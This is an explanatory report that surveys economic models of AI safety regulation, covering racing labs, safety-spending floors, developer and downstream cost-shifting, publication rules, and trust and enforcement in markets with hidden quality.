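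Recent sales figures suggest that having a better model gives a developer a moderate advantage, at least for now. Anthropic's revenue grew even in the quarter when its models fell behind its rivals'. In a winner-take-all market, it should have done much worse. The advantage might be far larger if a future model could speed up its own maker's research.

### Whether rivals slow down too

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. If one firm can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. Opponents of one-sided rules instead expect a rival not bound by them to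 press ahead.

In Gan's model, every lab has a stake that it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize. When one of several equal labs slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the stake, where N is the number of labs, and speed up if it is less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows, but with four the prize must be more than eight times the stake for the others to slow.

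Even when rivals slow down in response, they don't slow down much. In Gan's example with three labs, the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent. If one lab cuts its capability research from 50 percent of compute to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent, and the probability falls to 57 percent. If all three made the same cut, it would fall to 6 percent. The formulas also imply that a lab making this cut alone would see its chance of winning the prize fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent. If it cut only to 10 percent of compute, its chance would be about 19 percent and the probability of catastrophe would be 68 percent.

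*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at its own steady rate. Once the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If that danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (keeping level with safety knowledge) are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

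In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. A law that sped up safety research could therefore encourage restraint even in firms it did not bind, provided they could use the results. But Fudenberg and Koh treat the rate of safety progress as given, so they do not show that spending would raise it. They also find that racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close safety progress comes to the firms' top speed.

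Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until release, because a firm that stops holding back can build a lead before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, pacing then survives only if firms release models soon enough after building them. Requiring firms to report internal models might therefore do more to sustain pacing than requiring them to spend on safety.

### More competitors and more resources

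A safety rule with high fixed costs could drive small developers out of the market. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer firms would reduce the danger, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed when more firms are racing. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another firm.

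*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, suggests the opposite. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Because the two results conflict, they give little basis for judging a safety law by how many companies it drives out.

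In the models, cutting firms' resources can also make a race less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they also make it safer, because firms spend part of the gain on safety.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of more expensive compute depends mainly on how much harder safety becomes as models improve. If safety and performance respond equally to extra compute, raising its price makes the race safer only when a 1 percent gain in performance reduces safety by more than 1 percent. Otherwise it makes the race less safe, because labs cut their safety work along with everything else. Unlike a tax on chips, a spending floor could prevent that cut.

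A government that wanted to bind only its own developers could compensate them for the disadvantage. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because the lab gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing the race. A small subsidy can increase the risk by making the race closer. Their result assumes that the prize is fixed. If a better model always earned more, the subsidized lab would have less reason to slow down for safety.

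### Why developers may want a rule they will not adopt alone

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases, a firm can want a rule and still refuse to slow down first. Two level firms each earn 0.40 in the model's units if both pace themselves and about 0.345 if both race, so a law that made both pace themselves would raise their profits by 16 percent. But a firm with a slight lead over a rival that always races earns less by slowing down for a while (0.340) than by racing (0.345).

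Gan expresses the same problem as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that a lab demands before it accepts another month of delay. The danger here is the cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole race. The calculation for three labs has three steps:

1. Waiting a month costs a lab 0.25 percent of the value of its future profits. If a rule delays all three labs together, the month is worth it for them once it removes 0.25 percent of hazard.
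2. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Its hurdle is therefore three times as high, at 0.75 percent.
3. It would also lose ground to its two rivals. A month's head start changes the odds against each of them by 7.5 percent, and the prize makes up half of the industry's value, which adds 2 × 7.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent.

The hurdle totals about 8.3 percent, 33 times the hurdle for a common rule. This multiple depends heavily on the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the probability is 25 percent, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, still about seven times the hurdle for a common rule.

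A model by RAND, a research organization, likewise suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until someone designs a way to coordinate. A developer can therefore lobby for a safety law while racing as hard as it can without being hypocritical. It may also want protection from competitors, as critics of the September 2026 calls for a slowdown argued. The details of a law help distinguish these motives. A developer seeking relief from the race needs the law to cover its strongest rivals, whereas one seeking protection would prefer fixed costs that fall on small firms. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, which better fits a desire for relief from the race.

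Developers could also try to bind each other by agreement, but that is legally risky in the United States. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the executives' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

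The suit's claims are unproven, and similar public statements by several executives are weak evidence of a secret deal. But the suit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage joint pledges. Gan notes that American antitrust guidance calls for case-by-case review of qualifying joint research and standard-setting, and that even the White House accord, whose signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, may raise concerns. A statute avoids most of this problem because each company answers to the government instead of to its competitors. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law.

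### A common floor leaves labs free to race

Requiring every lab to meet the same minimum for safety spending burdens them equally, but it does not limit how fast they develop capabilities. When Gan raises the safety share of all three labs from 5 to 25 percent, they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would have fallen to roughly 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent, judging by Gan's results for more productive safety research.

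The response is too extreme to take literally, because a lab that spends 25 percent of its compute on safety and 75 percent on research has none left to serve customers. Labs in the model can do this because revenue earned along the way doesn't count in their payoffs. Real developers need that revenue to pay for chips, so the true offset is probably smaller. The same omission helps explain why Gan's best common rule cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, a level no developer would accept.

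If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, even without a law. In practice, labs keep some findings private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### A rival outside the law

An American law cannot set research budgets in China, so *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less left to learn as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The lag and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, not from measurements of American and Chinese models.

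The table compares rules that bind only the leader. The cushion is how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead, measured when that time is shortest. The two probabilities of catastrophe rest on different assumptions about whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other.

| Leader's policy | Cushion (months) | Catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe if it does not |
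|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9.9 | 80% | 99% |
| 25 percent on safety, taken from customers | 9.9 | 57% | 99% |
| 25 percent on safety, research cut to 5 percent | 4.5 | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause, safety research continues | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 1.5 | 97% | 99% |

In the model, a 25 percent safety floor does not reduce the leader's technical lead if the compute for it is taken from serving customers. This result addresses the competitiveness claim more directly than any other from these models, but only partly. The floor would take 20 of the 45 percentage points of compute that serve customers, or 44 percent of that compute, and the model ignores the lost sales, which would leave less money for chips.

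A cap on monthly risk does worse than no rule, because it slows the leader late in the race, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up with a dangerous model of its own. A one-sided rule can therefore increase the danger, depending on its design. The second column of probabilities gives reason to doubt all of these policies, since a floor on the leader achieves almost nothing if the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes.

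A treaty could bind the follower too. In Gan's illustration, the treaty has both countries pause capability research and continue safety research. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that is caught in time gets 1.0, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

Inspections must achieve that chance of detection before a cheating country can catch up, and the time available shrinks because compute keeps growing during the pause. A follower that starts cheating after two years needs only 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12. Faster detection costs more, and after 18.9 months the two countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

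Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would also extend the agreement, to 25.5 months in Gan's example, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Such terms matter most between close rivals. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement to hold unless monitoring became much cheaper.

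## Models of a safety minimum, and who ends up paying for it

In the race models, each lab makes a finished product, but much AI reaches users through a second company. Software that writes up a doctor's notes, for example, may run on a general-purpose model that the software company rents and adapts to medicine. A safety law can bind the model's developer, the downstream firm that adapts it, or both, and the choice affects how much each spends.

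Economists often model a law requiring safety spending as a safety minimum, a level of safety that a product or firm must reach. But a spending floor sets only how much a company must spend, so a wasteful company could meet it without making anything safer.

### How a weak minimum can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model one developer and one downstream firm. The developer first brings its AI model to some level of performance and safety, and the downstream firm can then raise either level. The two split the revenue in a fixed proportion, and each pays for its own work. Doubling a contribution quadruples its cost.

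In the simplest example, the firms split revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Each firm gets half of that, so it stops adding safety at 0.25, where a little more would cost as much as it earns. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose a law now requires the product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds, and makes the downstream firm responsible. The developer can now skip safety work entirely, because the downstream firm must supply the whole 0.4 before it can sell anything. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, and the product becomes less safe. Without the law, the downstream firm would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer would have lost 0.125 in revenue, more than it saved by skipping the work.

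Solving the model's equations for other minimums gives the results below. Profits include what each firm earns from performance, which the law leaves unchanged.

| Safety minimum | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4, downstream firm only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
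| 0.6, downstream firm only | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.4, developer only | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the downstream firm backfires, cutting safety by as much as a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game with this type of cost has some weak minimum that backfires, if both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without a law. They prove only that such a minimum exists. In their simulations with negotiated revenue splits, the range was narrow and the loss of safety modest. They warn against treating the results as policy advice.

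The table also shows that a minimum of 0.6 on the downstream firm makes the product safer but cuts that firm's profit by two thirds and raises the developer's by 30 percent. At 0.75 the downstream firm would earn nothing, and any stricter minimum would drive it out of the market unless the developer started contributing again. In this model, a developer would therefore welcome moderate safety rules for the companies that rent its AI models. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that looking for the single company best placed to prevent harm is a mistake, because a rule for one company changes what the others do.

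With adequate minimums for both firms, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a sixth. The firms could not have reached this result through a promise, because once the developer had added 0.5, the downstream firm would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. The developer would expect this and hold back too. A law solves the problem by requiring the downstream firm to add what it promised. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms negotiate how to split the revenue, and still found both minimums that backfired and minimums that raised both profits.

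The gain in profits depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, extra safety brings in no extra revenue, and the minimum only adds to developers' costs.

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois bind developers, and in this model a minimum on the developer alone never backfires. The risk of backfiring is greater with rules for particular uses of AI, such as medicine or hiring, when they bind only the downstream firm. Competition should reduce even that risk, because the frontier market has several developers, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that downstream firms with a choice would prefer a developer that had already done more of the safety work.

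### A model in which minimums do not backfire

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. AI lowers the firms' production costs, but accidents damage their reputations or bring penalties. Safety training makes accidents rarer, though each additional batch of training data helps less than the one before.

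The developer first chooses how much safety work to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm adds to the developer's safety work until another dollar of it would save only a dollar in accident costs. The firms then compete for customers.

Suppose the target is 10 units and the developer supplies 4, so each firm adds 6. A minimum of 8 changes nothing, because the total is already 10. A minimum of 12 makes each firm add 8 instead of 6. The developer does not cut its own work in response to either minimum, so total safety stays the same or rises.

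Even so, strict minimums make AI less worth using in Tsoy's model, because they push firms beyond the level of safety that suits them. If the firms pay a flat subscription, the developer bears part of the loss through a lower fee, and that part grows with its bargaining power. A strict enough minimum could lead firms to stop using AI, and one imposed on the developer could drive it out of the market. Either outcome would slow adoption, contrary to the trust claim. But trust hardly enters the model, since customers respond to prices and safety matters to firms only through the cost of accidents.

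A moderate minimum on the developer raises the industry's combined profit, as long as the firms were also doing safety work. The developer tends to do less safety work than would maximize that combined profit, because part of the benefit goes to the firms. But the developer had already chosen the level that was best for itself, so the minimum lowers its profit and the firms get the gain.

### Why the two models disagree

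Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and to their model's lack of competition and detailed bargaining. Competition alone cannot explain the difference, because each firm in Tsoy's main calculation chooses its safety work regardless of what its competitors spend. The downstream firm's response and the way the developer gets paid matter more.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, when there is no law, the downstream firm adds a fixed amount of safety however much the developer has done. A developer that cuts its own safety work therefore has a less safe product and earns less revenue. A legal minimum removes most of that loss, because the downstream firm has to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, firms make up the shortfall even without a law, so a weak minimum gives the developer no new reason to cut.

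The decisive assumption seems to be how the developer gets paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer takes its share of revenue before the downstream firm's costs are subtracted, so it can push work onto that firm without sharing the cost. In Tsoy's model, the two negotiate the fee after the developer has done its safety work. If the developer has done less, the downstream firm faces higher costs and will pay less for the model.

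Neither paper puts Tsoy's kind of fee into Laufer and colleagues' example. Suppose the firms agree on a flat fee after the developer has done its work, and split equally the revenue left after the downstream firm covers its own costs. The unregulated product then has a safety level of 0.75, and a minimum below 0.75 on the downstream firm doesn't change it. Such a minimum no longer backfires, even though the cost function is the same and there is still only one downstream firm.

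Many customers pay a posted price for each unit of text, which fits neither model exactly. If they can see that a developer has cut its safety work and can switch to a competitor, the developer loses sales, much as it loses fees in Tsoy's model. If they can't see the cut, the developer can make it without lowering its price, whether or not there is a minimum. Both models assume that downstream firms know how safe the developer's AI is. A duty to publish test results would make that assumption more realistic, and so make a minimum less likely to backfire.

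Tsoy's results apply to everyday errors such as bad advice and offensive answers. The model leaves out catastrophes and assumes the regulator enforces every minimum perfectly.

### A compute floor with compulsory publication

Perfect enforcement is a particularly strong assumption for a spending floor, because a developer can relabel capability research as safety research. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes a floor that counts only published safety research. The floor would start at about 5 percent of a developer's compute, a share small enough to do little harm even if the developer effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the floor to about 25 percent.

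A second minimum would reserve about 70 percent of compute for outside customers, leaving roughly 5 percent for capability research. A developer could try to evade this by becoming another company's "customer" and paying it to generate training data. The plan would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

Under the publication rule, a developer that used its safety compute for capability research would have to give the results to its competitors. Suppose a new training method would be worth $30 million to a developer that kept it secret, but only $5 million if every rival had it too. Publication removes most of the reason to cheat, but not all of it, because the floor requires the developer to use the compute anyway, and $5 million may still be more than it would gain from honest safety research.

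Mandatory publication can also hurt safety research. The most useful experiments may need the developer's latest models and production code, and a developer that must publish everything may use older or simpler ones instead. The plan therefore exempts some code in advance, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions, and the auditors would check the full records to make sure that any capability progress was still published.

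These exceptions are the weakest part of the plan, because a method that works only with one company's secret design is valuable to that company and easy to justify withholding. The AI Futures Project proposes an alternative that doesn't require publication. Auditors would check that the work is safety research and estimate how much its capability findings would be worth to the company, and regulators would adjust the floor to account for that value. This protects trade secrets but relies on judgements that publication makes less necessary.

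Even honest safety research advances capabilities somewhat. The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that using 25 percent of compute for safety helps capabilities as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. This raises the effective capability share from 5 percent to 10 percent.

Each developer subject to the minimum pays for its own safety research and gets everyone else's free. With three equal developers, each pays a third of the cost of a common pool. A less restricted rival abroad can read the same papers without paying anything. That puts the developers at a competitive disadvantage if the papers help the rival build better models, but it benefits everyone if they make the rival's models safer. The AI Futures Project would limit domestic publication to safety research, partly because publishing all AI research would give rivals more.

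### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

The 70 percent floor protects customers, so the extra safety compute would have to come from capability research. Gan examines whether that is the right choice, using the same single lab as before, which puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. At full speed, the lab reaches AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

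The regulator in the model tries to reduce that probability within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no new capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

If customers give up the compute at a constant rate, this budget raises safety's share of compute to 14.8 percent and cuts customers' share to 35.2 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using the same budget early works better. In the best such schedule that Gan found, safety gets more than a third of compute at the start and drops back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all the later dangers, and customers lose less at the start because the models are weaker and the lab has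 fewer chips.

Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research instead delays the finish by about three days, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage. Compute from this source therefore reduces the danger 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers. But customers have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when capability research ends.

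Which source is better to draw on depends on how much of the lab's compute customers could use after the finish. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, they would lose so much from a delay that they should give up compute now. If they could use less, some compute should come from capability research too. For instance, if customers could never use more than 45 percent, the best constant schedule leaves their share unchanged and cuts capability research to 40.7 percent, with a 55 percent probability of catastrophe.

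The threshold changes considerably with Gan's other assumptions. The last column below shows which source would be cheaper if customers could use all the compute freed from capability research. Their share would then be about 95 percent in most of these cases.

| Assumption changed | Threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% | Customers |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
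| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| 90% of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| The value of extra service levels off much faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% | Capability research |
| The lab takes 36 months instead of 18 | 60.9% | Customers |
| Full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25% | 63.5% | Customers |

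If the threshold is above 100 percent, a company loses less by taking safety compute from capability research, however much compute customers could use. The answer switches to capability research once that research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that such a company should take extra safety compute from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and ordinary internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

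The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from assumed rather than measured risks. Both the 75 percent and the judgement that good regulation could reduce it to 40 percent come from the AI Futures Project. The model then sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce exactly that reduction. It therefore assumes from the start that safety research works well. The same approach reduces a starting probability of 25 percent to 14 percent, and one of 5 percent to 2.6 percent.

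The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the lab finishes. If the danger continues, a constant safety share with the same cost to customers leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 99 percent in Gan's model. The comparison between customers and capability research is less sensitive to this assumption, since continuing danger raises the threshold by less than three percentage points.

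Gan also tests what happens when the regulator has to set the shares before it knows how safety research works. Uncertainty about how productive the research is adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk within the 11.5 percent budget. Uncertainty about whether the research also advances capabilities adds up to 5.9 points when customers can use all the released compute. This supports the AI Futures Project's idea of starting with a low floor and measuring how much capability progress the safety work produces.

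### Who pays in money

Gan's model has no prices, so "customers pay" means only that they receive less service. Who loses money depends largely on how many developers the floor forces to spend more on safety. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language-model output is just above one, so a 10 percent price rise reduces use by slightly more than 10 percent.

Suppose the elasticity is 1.1 and a safety minimum for every developer reduces the compute available to customers by 22 percent, as in Gan's constant schedule. Prices would rise by about 25 percent and developers' revenue would fall by only 2 percent, so customers would bear nearly the whole cost.

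A developer that faced the floor alone could not raise its prices as much, because customers would switch. If the elasticity of demand for its own products were 5, its price would rise by about 5 percent and its revenue would fall by 18 percent. The floor could therefore seriously handicap a single company even if it would be a minor expense for the industry as a whole.

Governments have other ways to get more safety work done, which distribute the cost differently:

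| Instrument | Who pays first | Where the cost may end up | Easiest way to evade or exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floor | Developer | Customers if all rivals face it, the developer's owners if not | Relabel capability research |
| Fine for accidents | Company responsible | Its owners, or its customers through prices | Hide accidents, or go bankrupt |
| Required outside audit | Usually the developer | Its owners or customers | Choose a lenient auditor |
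| Tax credit | Developer and taxpayers | Taxpayers, for the part the credit covers | Relabel capability research |
| Milestone payment | Developer until it succeeds | Taxpayers after success, the developer's owners after failure | Work to the test |

In Tsoy's model, fines for accidents raise safety spending and lower profits, just as a strict safety minimum does. Fines let a company choose the cheapest way to avoid accidents, and a careful company rarely has to pay them. But they do little to prevent a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. Audits mainly enforce other requirements, so most of their cost to a developer comes from the work needed to pass.

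In Tsoy's model, publicly funded subsidies raise both safety and profits, but only if they go to the right company. In the example with a target of 10 units, subsidizing the developer might lead it to supply 5 units instead of 4. The firms would then add 5 instead of 6, and the product would be no safer. Subsidizing the firms would raise the target. Subsidizing the developer increases total safety only when the developer already supplies so much that the firms add nothing.

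A tax credit subsidizes safety work by cutting a company's tax bill in proportion to its safety spending. It can be expensive for what it achieves. If a developer already spends $200 million a year on safety and a 20 percent credit persuades it to spend $250 million, the credit costs taxpayers $50 million, the full price of the extra work. An ordinary credit also does nothing for a company with no taxable profit, and many young developers have none. Developers would also have more reason to relabel other spending as safety than under a floor they already meet, because each relabelled dollar saves 20 cents in tax. A government could reduce relabelling by giving the credit only for published research.

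With milestone payments, the government pays a fixed sum when a developer reaches a specified result, such as a monitoring method that catches a given share of hidden sabotage in blind tests. Developers gain nothing by relabelling other work as safety spending, because the payment depends on the result. But they have to finance the work themselves and accept the risk of failure. If an attempt costs $20 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, the payment must exceed $80 million for the developer to expect a profit. The government also needs a test that developers cannot pass just by tailoring their work to it, and such tests are hard to design for the rarest and most serious dangers.

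Credits and milestone payments avoid handicapping a country's developers against foreign rivals only if the money comes from outside the industry. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of a subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit. If the tax were proportional to revenue, developers that did little safety work would help pay for those that did more, while foreign rivals not subject to the tax would pay nothing.

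## Models in which safety rules create trust and demand

In the models so far, customers either know how safe a product is or think mainly about its price. The claim that safety rules create trust concerns customers who hesitate to buy because they cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how a market can collapse when buyers cannot judge quality.

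### How hidden quality shrinks a market

In Akerlof's example, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owners know how good their cars are. At a price of 1, they offer only cars with a quality below 1, because the better ones are worth more to them than the price. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. A lower price doesn't help, because owners then withdraw the best of the remaining cars. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

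A developer whose safety work customers can't see is like the owner of a good car, except that the developer can also choose to make its product worse. Akerlof pointed out that when buyers judge goods by the average quality of a group of sellers, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group, so each seller has a reason to offer poor goods.

The AI market has not collapsed, and the argument applies most strongly to cautious buyers such as hospitals and banks. Akerlof also listed remedies that need no safety law, such as guarantees and brand names, which let disappointed customers punish the seller. Frontier developers have famous brands, but customers judge a brand by repeated experience, from which they learn little about rare disasters. A guarantee is also worthless if the damage would bankrupt the company.

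### What a minimum standard adds

A minimum standard is easy to add to Akerlof's example, which has none. Suppose a law bans the sale of cars with a quality below 0.5, enforcement is perfect and free, and buyers have plenty of money. At a price of 1.5, owners offer cars with qualities between 0.5 and 1.5. The average car on offer is worth exactly 1.5 to buyers, so half of all cars sell. The table gives the results for other minimums. Its last column compares the gains from trade with the gains if buyers could see quality for themselves.

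| Minimum quality | Share of all cars sold | Price | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No sales | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 67% | 2.00 | 89% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 2.25 | 75% |
| 1.50 | 25% | 2.63 | 44% |

Raising the minimum quality standard enlarges the market until the minimum reaches two thirds. Beyond that, a stricter standard removes cars that buyers would have wanted and raises the price of the rest. Owners of the best cars would still vote for a minimum of 1.5, because their cars would sell for 2.63 instead of 2.

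Hayne Leland examined this problem more generally in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) and found that minimum standards make society better off in a number of cases, but that an industry allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, standards help most when buyers care a lot about quality, higher prices deter few of them, and quality is cheap to provide. Leland also accepted that certification would probably work better than a ban, since buyers could still choose a cheaper uncertified product. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality is a general problem but concluded that it does not by itself justify a minimum standard.

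The companies in the White House accord are also writing minimum standards, but these bind only the companies themselves. Because the companies can't use the standards to shut out competitors, they have more reason to set them too low than too high.

A standard can enlarge a market and still reduce profits. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell model two firms that compete partly by offering different levels of quality. A minimum standard leads both to improve their products, cut their prices and sell more. Society gains, but the industry's profits fall because the two products have become more alike.

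Required testing can raise demand even if it barely improves safety. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) model a firm that needs approval from a regulator with a stricter standard than its own. In a simplified example, a product's record is equivalent to passing 2 of 8 trials, or 25 percent, and the regulator requires an expected pass rate of 28 percent. The firm would already sell the product but must run another trial, and a success raises the estimate to 3 of 9, or 33 percent. Buyers then face less uncertainty, so more of them try approved products, and they switch more readily to better ones. The model has only one firm and omits some of the costs of approval, so it cannot show whether the extra demand outweighs sales lost to foreign rivals.

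### Whose reputation improves

A firm's reputation can depend on how other firms behave. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, study goods such as fruit and toys, whose buyers may know the country of origin but not the producer. Each producer pays the full cost of better quality but gets only a fraction of the benefit, because the price depends on the average quality of all the country's producers.

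In an example that puts illustrative numbers into their equations, two countries have two firms each. Buyers will pay 4 more for each extra unit of quality, and making an item of quality k costs k²/2. A firm with its own reputation would choose a quality of 4, but two firms that share a reputation each choose only 2. With a straight-line demand curve, each of the four firms earns a profit of 1.44.

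If one country requires a quality of 3, profits there rise to 4.41 per firm, and profits in the other country fall to 0.36. The regulated firms' costs rise from 2 to 4.5 per item, but their price rises from 3.2 to 6.6. Total sales in the two countries grow by an eighth. McQuade and colleagues prove that these effects always go in the same direction in their model, provided the standard is no stricter than a firm with its own reputation would choose. In the example, a standard of 6 would leave all four firms with their original profits, and anything stricter would leave the regulated firms with lower profits than the unregulated ones.

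Of these models, this one most directly supports the trust claim, because in it a one-sided rule helps the developers it binds and hurts their less restricted rivals. But the result depends on buyers judging products by country. If buyers judged each company separately, good developers would already get the full reward for their safety work, and the law would add little. If they treated all AI as equally risky, every developer would sell at the same price, and those under the law would have higher costs. Both happen to some extent in the AI market. Business customers usually know which company's model they are renting, but an accident at one company may frighten people away from AI in general.

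### Why a regulator might not enforce the rule

A standard that nobody enforces gives buyers little reason for trust. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models populations of users, developers and regulators, in which people copy whoever in their own group earns most. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to make it safe, and regulators, who may be private auditors, choose whether to enforce the rules. The table uses typical values from the paper and assumes that the user adopts the system and that unsafe AI does slight harm.

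| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Shirks | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Shirks | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, a safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose the 0.5 they spent, and everyone else gets nothing.

When the regulator enforces the rules, a developer does better by being safe. But the regulator always does better by not enforcing them, since enforcement costs money and users cannot see whether it happened. Developers then stop paying for safety, and users stay away. Larger fines make no difference, because the regulator does not impose them. If unsafe AI is still of some use, people adopt it anyway, and the market grows while the AI remains unsafe.

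One solution is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If the reward is 1.5 after the cost of punishment and every user adopts AI, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce. This can create an endless cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody to catch, and developers become unsafe again. In the paper's simulations of finite populations, the reward alone does not produce lasting trust if unsafe AI does users net harm.

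The other solution is to show users each regulator's record, so that they can adopt AI only when the regulator does its job. A regulator that shirks then loses the payoff of 4 it earns from adoption. If developers are safe, regulators gain from enforcing the rules as long as more than one potential user in eight adopts AI on this condition. But if enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, it costs more than adoption brings in, and regulators shirk again. Careful users who wait for enforcement can then miss out on AI that would have been useful to them.

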